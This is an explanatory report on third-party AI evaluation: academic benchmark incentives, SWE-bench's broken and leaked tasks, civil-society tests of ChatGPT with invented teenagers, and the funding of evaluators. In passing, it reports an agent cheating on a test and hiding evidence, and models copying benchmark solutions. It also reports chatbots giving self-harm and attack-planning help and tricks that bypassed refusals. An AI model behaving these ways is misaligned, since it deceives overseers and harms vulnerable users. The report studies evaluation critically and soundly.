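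The two kinds of harm also overlap. An agent that cheats on a test and hides the evidence is both a warning about loss of control and a practical problem for a company that uses the agent to write software. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a real organisation. METR's work can therefore help people who don't share its long-term fears, although it doesn't show whether a model works worse in Swahili.

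An organisation with limited staff can reasonably specialise, and a donor who supports METR because of catastrophic risk wouldn't necessarily pay for research on stereotypes. Neglecting a subject is more serious when only an evaluator with inside access could study it. For example, METR could use its questionnaires and interviews to investigate who labelled a model's training data and what they earned. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of that subject.

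## What do university researchers and PhD students evaluate, and what rewards them for it?

University researchers can usually choose their subjects more freely than staff at a company or a single-mission non-profit, but they need results they can publish. Their best-known product is the public benchmark. Its makers can publish a paper about it, other researchers can cite it, and companies can advertise their scores on it. Researchers get much less reward for checking and correcting a benchmark afterwards.

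### Why a new benchmark is worth more than an old one

Academic careers depend heavily on publishing in competitive conferences and journals. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), a paper on software engineering research, argues that publishers, employers and funders in that field all reward novelty. Reviewers hold replications (repeats of earlier studies) to a higher standard, and work on shared tools may not count towards promotion. One participant complained that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new' rather than consolidating our knowledge".

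Research on AI evaluation probably works much the same way. Suppose a researcher publishes a benchmark of 1,000 questions and learns a year later that 80 of the answers are wrong. Correcting them might take a month and would make the scores in other people's papers out of date. She would get another publication from a second benchmark but not from the correction.

Conferences also influence how long a benchmark lasts. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scores benchmarks on how well they guard against various problems, and the vast majority do badly on longevity. The paper attributes this more to the makers' goals than to poor design. Most of the makers are academics, and the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, strongly encourages them to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. Once the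 questions are public, they can leak into training data.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in citations between 31 benchmarks for the safety of language models and 382 other papers on the same subjects. Those subjects were hallucination, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The other papers came from lists of prominent work, so benchmarks might do better against average papers.

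A few benchmarks do become famous. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song et al., 2026) lists about 7,800 citations for MMLU and 2,400 for SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. The small chance of creating a benchmark as famous as MMLU may itself motivate researchers.

Chu and colleagues found that benchmark makers look after their code somewhat better than other researchers do, updating it more often. But the team found no significant link between a benchmark's citations and the quality or maintenance of its code. They compared at most 27 sets of code, so they could easily have missed a modest link.

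Benchmarks tended to be cited more often if their code ran, and if they had a prominent co-author. The rank correlation between a benchmark's citations per day and the highest h-index among its authors was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Well-known researchers may attract more attention, or they may write more useful benchmarks.

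Two doctoral researchers each tried to run the code for every benchmark that had any, which took more than 220 hours in total. Of the 31 benchmarks, 12 ran without changes, about nine ran after repairs, three didn't run within four hours and seven had no code. Repairs also make results harder to compare, because research groups that fix the same benchmark differently may report different scores for the same model without knowing why.

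### PhD students as evaluators

PhD students probably do much of the work on academic benchmarks, but studies of benchmarks don't usually distinguish them from senior researchers. Chu and colleagues, for example, recorded the authors' institutions and citation counts but not their career stages.

A professor with a permanent post can spend a year replicating other people's results, but a PhD student has only a few years to publish enough for a thesis and a first job. When a student who built a benchmark leaves, there may be nobody left who knows its code well. The supervisor is still named on the paper but has new students with new projects.

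Small computing budgets also limit what students can test. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer scientists about leaderboards. All three participants who work on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models. One said, "I don't have the resources that a researcher in Google would have". Reviewers sometimes asked why a study hadn't used larger models, which the researchers couldn't afford to run.

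This pressure varies between fields. Researchers who study how people use computers told the same interviewers that their reviewers accept older models. Privacy researchers said their field judges a paper by its theoretical guarantees, such as a proof that a method leaks no more than a stated amount of information. A student testing how people use a chatbot may therefore need much less computing power than one ranking chatbots by ability.

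Most students also have only public access to commercial models, so they can't see the training data. If a model answers a benchmark question correctly, they may not know whether it worked out the answer or memorized it during training. And the company can withdraw the model before anyone repeats the test.

These limits can push students towards neglected subjects. One language researcher in *The Trust Paradox* looked for gaps in leaderboard coverage instead of competing on benchmarks where most models already do well. A student who can't afford to test fifty models on mathematics may be able to test five on medical advice in Bengali, and is more likely to be the first to do so.

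Some students later work for the companies whose models they tested, and others start their own companies, as the founders of Arena did. A student who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it, but also a reason to build a hard test that its engineers will notice. The wish to be noticed probably favours tests of skills that companies want to improve, such as programming, over studies of how much those companies pay the people who label their data.

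### Open methods, breadth and freedom to criticise

Academic norms make it easier to check how a test works. Chu and colleagues found public code or data for 87% of the benchmark papers and 44% of the other papers. Anyone can read the questions in a typical university benchmark, look for errors and run them on another model. Gray Swan keeps the questions behind its safety rankings secret, so readers have to trust them.

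Academics also cover a wider range of subjects than developers, because they don't have to show that a test will help sell a product. The peer-reviewed papers that Reuel and colleagues collected report in detail on bias and privacy, which most release reports omit. But this range has limits. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes an earlier analysis, co-written by Kraft, of 20 sets of questions and answers. Most of the popular ones came from elite Western institutions, and several contained a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places, so a model can do well on them and still know little about a country such as Nigeria.

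People also may not use the full variety of benchmarks that academics publish. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites evidence that research increasingly concentrates on a small set of datasets from a few powerful institutions. A benchmark for a neglected language, for example, may exist for years without appearing in any system card.

Researchers with no commercial tie to a developer can publish findings that embarrass it, although their legal protection is uncertain. They also criticise each other's work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss the weaknesses of benchmarks. More than half appeared in 2023 or later. The weaknesses include misaligned incentives and tests that don't measure what their names suggest.

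That last problem is common. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which more than half of the benchmarks relied on a contested definition of what they measured or gave none. Nearly half offered neither an argument nor evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. A small budget doesn't excuse a missing definition, because researchers can define a term like "reasoning" without buying computing time.

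### How academic benchmarks differ from the ones companies report

Xuan and colleagues compared 360 academic benchmark papers from 2024 to 2026 with 43 families of benchmarks in recent reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. They sorted both groups into three types, which the table illustrates with examples from programming.

| Type of test | What the evaluator judges | Example |
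|---|---|---|
| Response-centred | A final answer to a fixed question | The model writes a short function |
| Task-driven | The outcome of a task that may involve tools or several steps | The model repairs a bug in a large program |
| Interactive | How the system acts as well as the outcome, when its actions affect what happens next | An agent makes a mistake during the repair, notices it and recovers without damaging other files |

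The academic papers leaned more towards response-centred tests, and the company reports more towards the other two types. If the two groups really had the same mix of types, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (chi-squared = 7.09, p = 0.029). The difference is fairly small, with an association across the 403 items of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V).

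Xuan and colleagues suggest that academics value tests that others can repeat and compare, while companies need to know how a product behaves over a long task. They don't regard the academic tests as less sophisticated. Cost may also affect which tests academics choose, because a student can score a thousand short answers cheaply, but a thousand long tasks require much more computing time and a working copy of the software for each attempt.

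The comparison doesn't cleanly separate academics from companies. The researchers chose the 360 papers by publication venue, citations or popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, not by the authors' employers, so the academic group may include papers by company researchers. Companies also report scores on benchmarks that academics wrote, including SWE-bench. The study therefore compares what researchers publish with what companies select, rather than what each group writes.

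The papers' age may also explain part of the gap. They go back to 2024, while the company reports were the most recent available, and task-driven and interactive benchmarks have become more common over time. The difference might be smaller if the comparison included only papers from 2026. An AI model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. Its labels had matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time on a test set.

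### Makers who don't know whether anyone uses their tests

Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interviewees often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but said "we didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

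Four of the five interviewees worked in industry at the time, and two of these also had substantial academic experience. For safety decisions at their own companies, those in industry relied on red-teaming, logs of user activity and user feedback, not published benchmarks. One thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and another worried that the tests could give developers a false sense of safety.

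Only one of the five, who worked in industry, regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expected models to learn any question he published. The other four had made no updates and planned none. The man who had used Hugging Face had meant to improve his benchmark, but lost the incentive when he heard so little about its use.

The one interviewee who worked at a university had built a mental health benchmark that would have taken a lot of work to keep current. Even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. He had to organise training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling, and fit them around the experts' schedules. An update would need new data, which he found hard to get, and presumably more of the experts' time.

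Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, especially since Li and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and social media. The interviews are also more informative about industry than about universities, but they suggest that people outside universities neglect old benchmarks too.

The interviewees brought up leaked questions themselves, even though the interviewers had tried to keep the conversation on a different problem, how the meaning of a concept such as "harm" changes over time. Their worries about leaks are more convincing because the interviewers didn't suggest them.

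A benchmark's maker has no simple way to find out who uses it, because no central record exists. Chu and colleagues had to use citations and GitHub stars as substitutes for usage data. The Evaluation Cards database could help a little, since it lists who has reported a score on each benchmark. But it wouldn't show that a company had tried a benchmark internally and found it useless, which might be the most helpful thing for its maker to know.

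### SWE-bench, from university project to flawed standard

A team mostly from Princeton University, including several graduate students, created SWE-bench in 2023. They collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task gives an AI system a bug report or request that the project's programmers had already dealt with, along with the code as it was before their change. The system has to edit the code to solve the problem.

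A program then scores the edit by running two sets of tests, neither of which the AI system sees. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass if the edit solved the problem. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass if the edit didn't break anything else.

This design suited a university budget because the projects' programmers had already written the problems, solutions and tests. But they wrote the tests to check their own solutions, not every reasonable alternative. One task is to fix a setting that the software ignores. The hidden test passes only solutions that display a particular warning, word for word, but the task description doesn't include that warning.

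Academics, especially the benchmark's makers, submitted the first results to the public leaderboards, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). Companies soon joined them. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted the entries up to September 2025 on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a later version with 500 tasks.

| Who submitted the entry | Entries | Separate submitters | Highest score |
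|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 74 | 34 | 76.8% |
| Universities | 42 | 5 | 67.6% |
| University spin-offs and joint teams | 13 | 10 | 64.6% |
| Open-source groups and unknown | 4 | 4 | 74.6% |

Three universities made 39 of the 42 academic entries. Nearly all 42 came with open code, compared with 45% of entries from small companies and 32% from publicly traded ones. Martinez and Franch also note that SWE-bench's makers actively maintain its leaderboards. Because the benchmark is famous, this work may bring them rewards that maintaining an obscure one would not.

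OpenAI created the 500-task version of SWE-bench with some of the benchmark's original authors. It wanted to use the benchmark to assess whether its models could work autonomously, which its safety framework treats as a risk. Unfair tasks would have made a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it was. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one. Even at ten minutes per check, that would be about 850 hours of skilled work, which few PhD students could pay for.

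The screening removed 68.3% of those tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution, with some tasks in both groups. OpenAI was deliberately strict and removed a task if even one reviewer raised a serious objection, so some of the rejected tasks were probably fine.

With the best open-source set-up, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Removing questions doubled the score of OpenAI's own model, which invites suspicion, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. This suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

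Developers then used SWE-bench Verified to advertise their models until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). A model that solved every task except these would score about 83.6%, so the leading models had little room left to improve by solving sound tasks.

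Some models could also recall answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced parts of the original solutions or descriptions for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. Researchers elsewhere could run a similar check, because it doesn't require access to the models' training data.

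OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but it had similar problems. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that Scale AI released the benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

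Outsiders had also found faults in SWE-Bench Pro. In the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one contributor said he had audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. He reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. A commercial owner with more money than a university group doesn't necessarily maintain a benchmark better.

SWE-bench Verified is still available, but the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. The essay will appear in *Communications of the ACM*, a major computing journal, so critical work on an old benchmark can sometimes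 earn a publication too.

### Would secret questions help?

OpenAI has asked academics and companies to write more benchmarks in private. Outsiders could not find errors in those benchmarks like the ones in SWE-bench. A student whose conference encourages open data would also have to choose between a private benchmark that lasts longer and an open one that is easier to publish.

Secrecy may also affect what companies try to improve. Dave and colleagues simulated six AI developers, their customers, funders and a regulator. The developers gradually learned which abilities raised their benchmark scores and invested in them. The simulated benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers did, so the developers improved a different mix of abilities from the one customers needed. Making the benchmarks private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks,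 but widened the gap on the other three. The private clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, gave more credit for general reasoning, where the developers were strong, and less for medical knowledge. The researchers set the benchmarks' weights themselves, and they use the simulation to generate hypotheses about real companies for testing, not to predict what a market will do.

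## What do civil-society groups test, and how do they manage without inside access?

Civil-society groups usually start with the people a product has harmed or might harm, and test the product as those people would use it. A child-safety group worried about suicidal teenagers opens a ChatGPT account as a teenager, whereas a university team studying the same problem might write a benchmark and run it on twenty models. The group also wants somebody, such as the company, a court or parents, to act on the result.

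The Christchurch Call Foundation, for example, grew out of the 2019 attack in New Zealand in which a terrorist livestreamed the murder of 51 Muslim worshippers. It brings together governments, technology companies and civil society. The foundation has used its Elevate benchmark to test 11 chatbots for the risk that they radicalise a user who arrives with a grievance (Jankowicz, 2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*).

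Groups that want companies to remedy problems sometimes test the remedies too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, checked how OpenAI handles complaints from users in the European Union and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. No benchmark would have revealed this failure, because it was in the company's procedures and not in the model.

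Researchers have paid little attention to civil-society evaluators. Only one of the ten people Reuel and colleagues interviewed worked for a civil-society organisation, and nobody seems to have counted the evaluations these groups have done. Outsiders know the groups' methods mainly from the groups' own reports and from journalists.

### Testing without the company's help

A group without inside access can still test an AI product by opening an account. Its staff pose as users, follow a script and record the answers. This tests the whole product, including age checks and parental alerts that a test of the model alone would miss.

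*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which identifies failures, from field testing, which shows how often those failures occur in regular use. Scripted accounts are closer to red-teaming, because the tester has decided in advance to pose as a teenager in crisis. At public red-teaming events, people from outside the industry try to make a model fail. A nurse or a teacher may think of a failure that a programmer wouldn't, but the event doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

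The table lists other ways to get evidence from outside. Most of the examples come from *AI auditing*, which also covers journalists and academics who use the same methods.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts posing as users | Tests of ChatGPT with invented teenagers | Doesn't show how often real users meet the problem |
| Data donated by users | A study of targeted advertising on Facebook by The Markup, a news organisation | Volunteers may differ from other users |
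| Public records requests | The American Civil Liberties Union's work on government algorithms | Usually limited to public bodies |
| Workshops with affected people | A university study of child-welfare algorithms with families and front-line staff | Reveals concerns but not error rates |
| Examination ordered by a court | Facial recognition in Buenos Aires | Requires a lawsuit |

### Three invented 13-year-olds

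In August 2025 CCDH published a test of how ChatGPT treats vulnerable teenagers. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, with scripts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. Each script had 20 prompts, and the researchers recorded conversations of up to two hours. ChatGPT gave one of the invented teenagers advice on self-harm within two minutes, and it produced a suicide plan within 65, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*

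Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges. As PBS reported, they found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how the chatbot responds in such situations.

CCDH's headline figure of 53% came from a different part of the study. The researchers also sent their prompts through the API, the interface software developers use, and classified 638 of the 1,200 answers as harmful. The API does not reproduce everything a teenager's account does, so 53% isn't the failure rate of the product teenagers use.

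The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,200 answers, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Vilcarino (2025) reports 20 prompts for each of the three teenagers, or 60 in total, so each prompt received about 20 answers. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if all 1,200 answers were independent, and about 13 if there were only 60 independent observations. Neither figure accounts for CCDH choosing the prompts itself instead of sampling them from real conversations.

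OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the report. CCDH may have contributed, but state attorneys general were also putting pressure on AI companies, with letters warning them about child safety. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), a statement to the US Senate on behalf of the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, cites these letters.

CCDH tested ChatGPT again in 2026 to check OpenAI's promises about the new protections. It classified 41% of the answers as harmful, and 82% when its researchers used simple tricks to get round a refusal. ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all the cases where CCDH thought it should have. These figures come from CCDH's press release, reprinted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The fall from 53% in the first report to 41% is poor evidence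 of progress, because the earlier figure came from the API and the later test examined protections that OpenAI introduced only after that report.

In November 2026, the week before CCDH published the new results, Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled parents. CCDH says its 2025 research is helping the state's case.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

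Common Sense Media had a better opportunity to measure a change because its Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. After confirming that the new version was active, the testers reran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

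ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But it fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most severe kinds of harm, and some results were worse than before the launch.

The table sets the main criticisms beside OpenAI's replies, which Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports.

| What the testers found | What OpenAI replied |
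|---|---|
| On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, they could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert | Much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
| ChatGPT missed more than one in four cases where it should have referred the user to crisis support | The company's larger dataset shows that under-18s saw more hotline information during the period |
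| Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the user claimed to be 13 | Age prediction relies on several signals and can take two weeks, and users get some extra protection meanwhile |
| Teenagers could easily leave Study Mode during hours set by a parent | This flexibility is intentional |

The dispute over alerts is the easiest to settle. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count. The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and suggests that ChatGPT responds to a build-up of these conversations rather than to the severity of any one message. OpenAI's explanation would also account for this pattern, because those older accounts would have finished linking. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by linking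 a new account, waiting until the controls are active and then sending one message that clearly calls for an alert. CCDH's later finding that alerts almost never arrived would count against OpenAI's explanation if CCDH's researchers had waited long enough.

Both sides could be right about crisis referrals. ChatGPT might show hotline numbers more often than before and still omit them in a quarter of the cases that need them. OpenAI's figure counts the times ChatGPT displayed help but not the times it should have, so the figure could rise simply because more teenagers discussed a crisis.

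The two sides disagree about the purpose of Study Mode, so more testing wouldn't settle their argument. OpenAI says it never intended a lock, which fits its help pages, where parents choose when new chats "start in Study mode". But its launch announcement promised a mode that parents could control, so a parent might reasonably have expected a lock.

The comparison before and after the launch can't show whether the teen version caused every result that got worse, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model for all users during the same weeks. The institute could have checked by running the same prompts on adult accounts at both times.

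Common Sense Media's funders include OpenAI, whose products it tests, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense Media says it keeps full editorial control, and it urged OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe.

### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

CCDH has also compared companies with one another. In March 2026, it and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots, described in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and wrote 18 scenarios about attacks such as school shootings and bombings, with hints of the user's motive that a chatbot could have noticed.

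Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its answers.

Gizmodo called the findings alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are too few for precise rates, and a small difference between two chatbots could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is much too large to be explained that way. The gap also suggests that better safeguards are technically possible, which a test of one chatbot couldn't have shown.

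### Are the prompts, the aims and the timing fair?

A company can fairly object that these groups choose prompts to produce shocking answers. The 41% failure rate in CCDH's second ChatGPT test covers only answers to dangerous questions, and most questions teenagers ask are about something else. If one teenage conversation in 1,000 resembled the script, a 41% failure rate would affect about four conversations in 10,000. Even at that low rate, ten million teenagers having one conversation a week each would have about 4,000 harmful conversations every week.

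Whether the choice of prompts matters depends on the claim. If a company promises to alert parents when their child is in danger, a few realistic failures are enough to show that parents can't rely on the alerts. CCDH takes this view, arguing that safeguards shouldn't "fail even once". But a few failures don't show how many children the problem affects. The company could estimate that from its logs of real conversations, so it is in a good position to answer the objection with data.

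These groups also have a cause to promote. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) opens by describing the organisation's work as research, public campaigns and policy advocacy. The group used its study of violent attacks in a petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, which collects names and email addresses. A finding that chatbots were mostly safe would have been much less useful for the petition.

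An evaluator's aims are a reason to check its work rather than dismiss it. If the group publishes its prompts and the answers, outsiders can check a scripted conversation more easily than most evaluations, because anyone can try the same prompts. The Associated Press read CCDH's conversations itself. A group's judgments about which answers are "harmful" are harder to check, so an independent second opinion on a sample of the answers would help.

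Companies change their products constantly, so a published result may be out of date within weeks. Screen recordings show how a product behaved during the test, which may be enough for a court, but a parent needs to know how it behaves now. CCDH and Common Sense Media have both repeated tests after OpenAI announced improvements. Repeating tests takes more staff time than producing a single report, but less than designing a new study.

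### Which audits led to consequences?

In *AI auditing*, Abeba Birhane and four colleagues compared auditors by what happened after they published. They reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalists, civil-society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They judged that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. Civil-society audits also often had significant effects, frequently through legal action, while the effects of academic audits were usually unclear.

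| Auditor | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | The Markup and ProPublica | The end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Civil-society group | American Civil Liberties Union | An injunction that stopped algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
| Non-profit law firm | Foxglove | The UK Home Office stopped using a visa algorithm |
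| Regulator | The UK's Information Commissioner | A £12.7 million fine for TikTok over children's data |
| University researchers | Gender Shades, a study of bias in facial analysis | Companies improved their systems |
| Consultancy | ORCAA's audit of the hiring company HireVue | HireVue stopped using facial analysis, but only after a civil-society group complained to a US regulator |

Birhane and colleagues think auditors get more results when they name a particular product, state what should change and take their findings to people who can act on them. Academics often do no more than publish their findings. Among academic audits of specific products, models or algorithms, only 14% of abstracts mention accountability, while about a third mention bias.

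The comparison probably makes journalists and civil-society groups look more effective than they are. The researchers searched broadly for academic papers, but outside universities they picked already prominent organisations, including two newsrooms and six civil-society groups. They are likely to have had some success, and a small charity whose report changed nothing is unlikely to appear. The study therefore can't give a success rate for either group. Its definition of impact is also broad enough to include press coverage.

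How the study labels groups also matters. It counts Foxglove as a law firm, although Foxglove is a non-profit that campaigns for people with little power and would fit equally well among the civil-society groups. In the HireVue case, the consultancy had inside access, but the company acted only when an outside group went to a regulator. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor matters less than the audit's goal, its target and how it is communicated.

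### Systems that nobody outside can open

Researchers can test ChatGPT by opening an account, but they can't do the same with an algorithm that a ministry uses to decide which families to investigate. Testing such a system from outside requires official records, a court order or the cooperation of the people it affects. All of these take money and time, and in much of the world no group has enough of either.

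In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published external audits and assessments of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, and no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms, and the researchers who listed them often couldn't tell whether one was still in use.

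Civil-society groups have occasionally got a system examined from the inside. In Buenos Aires, ODIA and CELS brought a constitutional challenge against a facial recognition system that the law restricted to finding fugitives. The court ordered experts to examine it, and they found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. In 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links people's official records. The authorities refused access, so Amnesty published its method and its human rights findings instead.

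An audit with inside access can find problems that these groups cannot. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm, but actually predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates families. Eticas tested five possible targets and found that the model used programme entry because it was the easiest to predict, not because it was the closest to the harm itself. The model is therefore likely to overlook abused children who never come to the authorities' attention.

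The model's advertised score was 0.94, meaning that if one picks a child who was later separated and another who wasn't, the model gives the first a higher score 94% of the time. But caseworkers need to know how many children it misses at the threshold they use. About 3 in 1,000 children enter the programme, and the system raises an alert for the 5% with the highest scores. Among 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000 and catch about 220 of the 300 who were later separated, while the other 80 would appear to be at low risk.

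The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is funding, not a lack of skill or suitable methods. Small teams carried out all of Eticas's projects in these regions on modest budgets, and each project happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it. The argument also suits Eticas, which sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They may have missed some hard-to-find reports, particularly in local languages. But even if they found only half of the reports, the total would be fewer than forty in ten years for regions where most of the world's people live.

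## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Funders first influence evaluations by deciding which ones to pay for. Each of Eticas's projects in poorer countries happened only because an outside agency funded it. Funding can also affect how evaluators run a test, how they word the result and whether anyone publishes it. A rule that prevents one of these kinds of influence may not prevent the others.

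| What money could change | Example | How outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | A developer pays for tests of coding and none of privacy | Compare the subjects that different funders support |
| The conduct of the test | The tester gives the funder's model more attempts than its rivals | Repeat the test with the same settings |
| The wording of the result | A summary reports "no evidence of danger" after a test too weak to find any | Compare the summary with the data |
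| The decision to publish | A poor result stays in an internal report | Very difficult, unless the evaluator announced the test beforehand |

Even without instructions from a funder, an evaluator who hopes for another grant can choose a topic that suits the funder.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators get the most reward for dramatic tests of what a model can do. The press likes the results, and developers can use them as advertising, as OpenAI did with its ExploitBench score. Studies of what a model tends to do in ordinary use attract less attention. A headline that a model "could" deceive its users draws almost as much attention if the model does so 1% of the time as if it does so 50% of the time, so an evaluator gains little by measuring the rate carefully. Leicht offers no data for this argument, but developers do decide which outside tests to support with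 access and which to feature in their system cards.

A developer can influence what an evaluator publishes without paying it. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

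### A small group of funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counts the evaluations in system cards and traces the evaluators' funding. The same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources recur, and funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if evaluators drew their funders at random. In some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps test the developer's own models.

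Concentration of funding probably matters most for the choice of topic. Suppose three non-profits all depend on one foundation that worries about biological weapons. All three may test for that risk honestly and well but ignore privacy. They could also all lose their funding if the foundation changed its priorities.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some connections. It also doesn't test whether the money changed any results.

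In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and finds a recurring pattern, with a few exceptions. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a group called "Cleaner Futures" that inspected oil companies with money from a charity linked to the oil industry.

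The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, which is Bak-Coleman's main concern. It is less useful for predicting which way an evaluator would be biased, because the donors have conflicting motives. Many of them give to AI safety because they think AI is dangerous, but some of them also get richer when AI companies do well.

An evaluator's funding can also come from a rival of the developer it assesses. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman's second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), uses this case to argue that rules about independence should cover a developer's rivals. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of Goodfire's investors could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic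 has any control over Goodfire.

### What Transluce discloses

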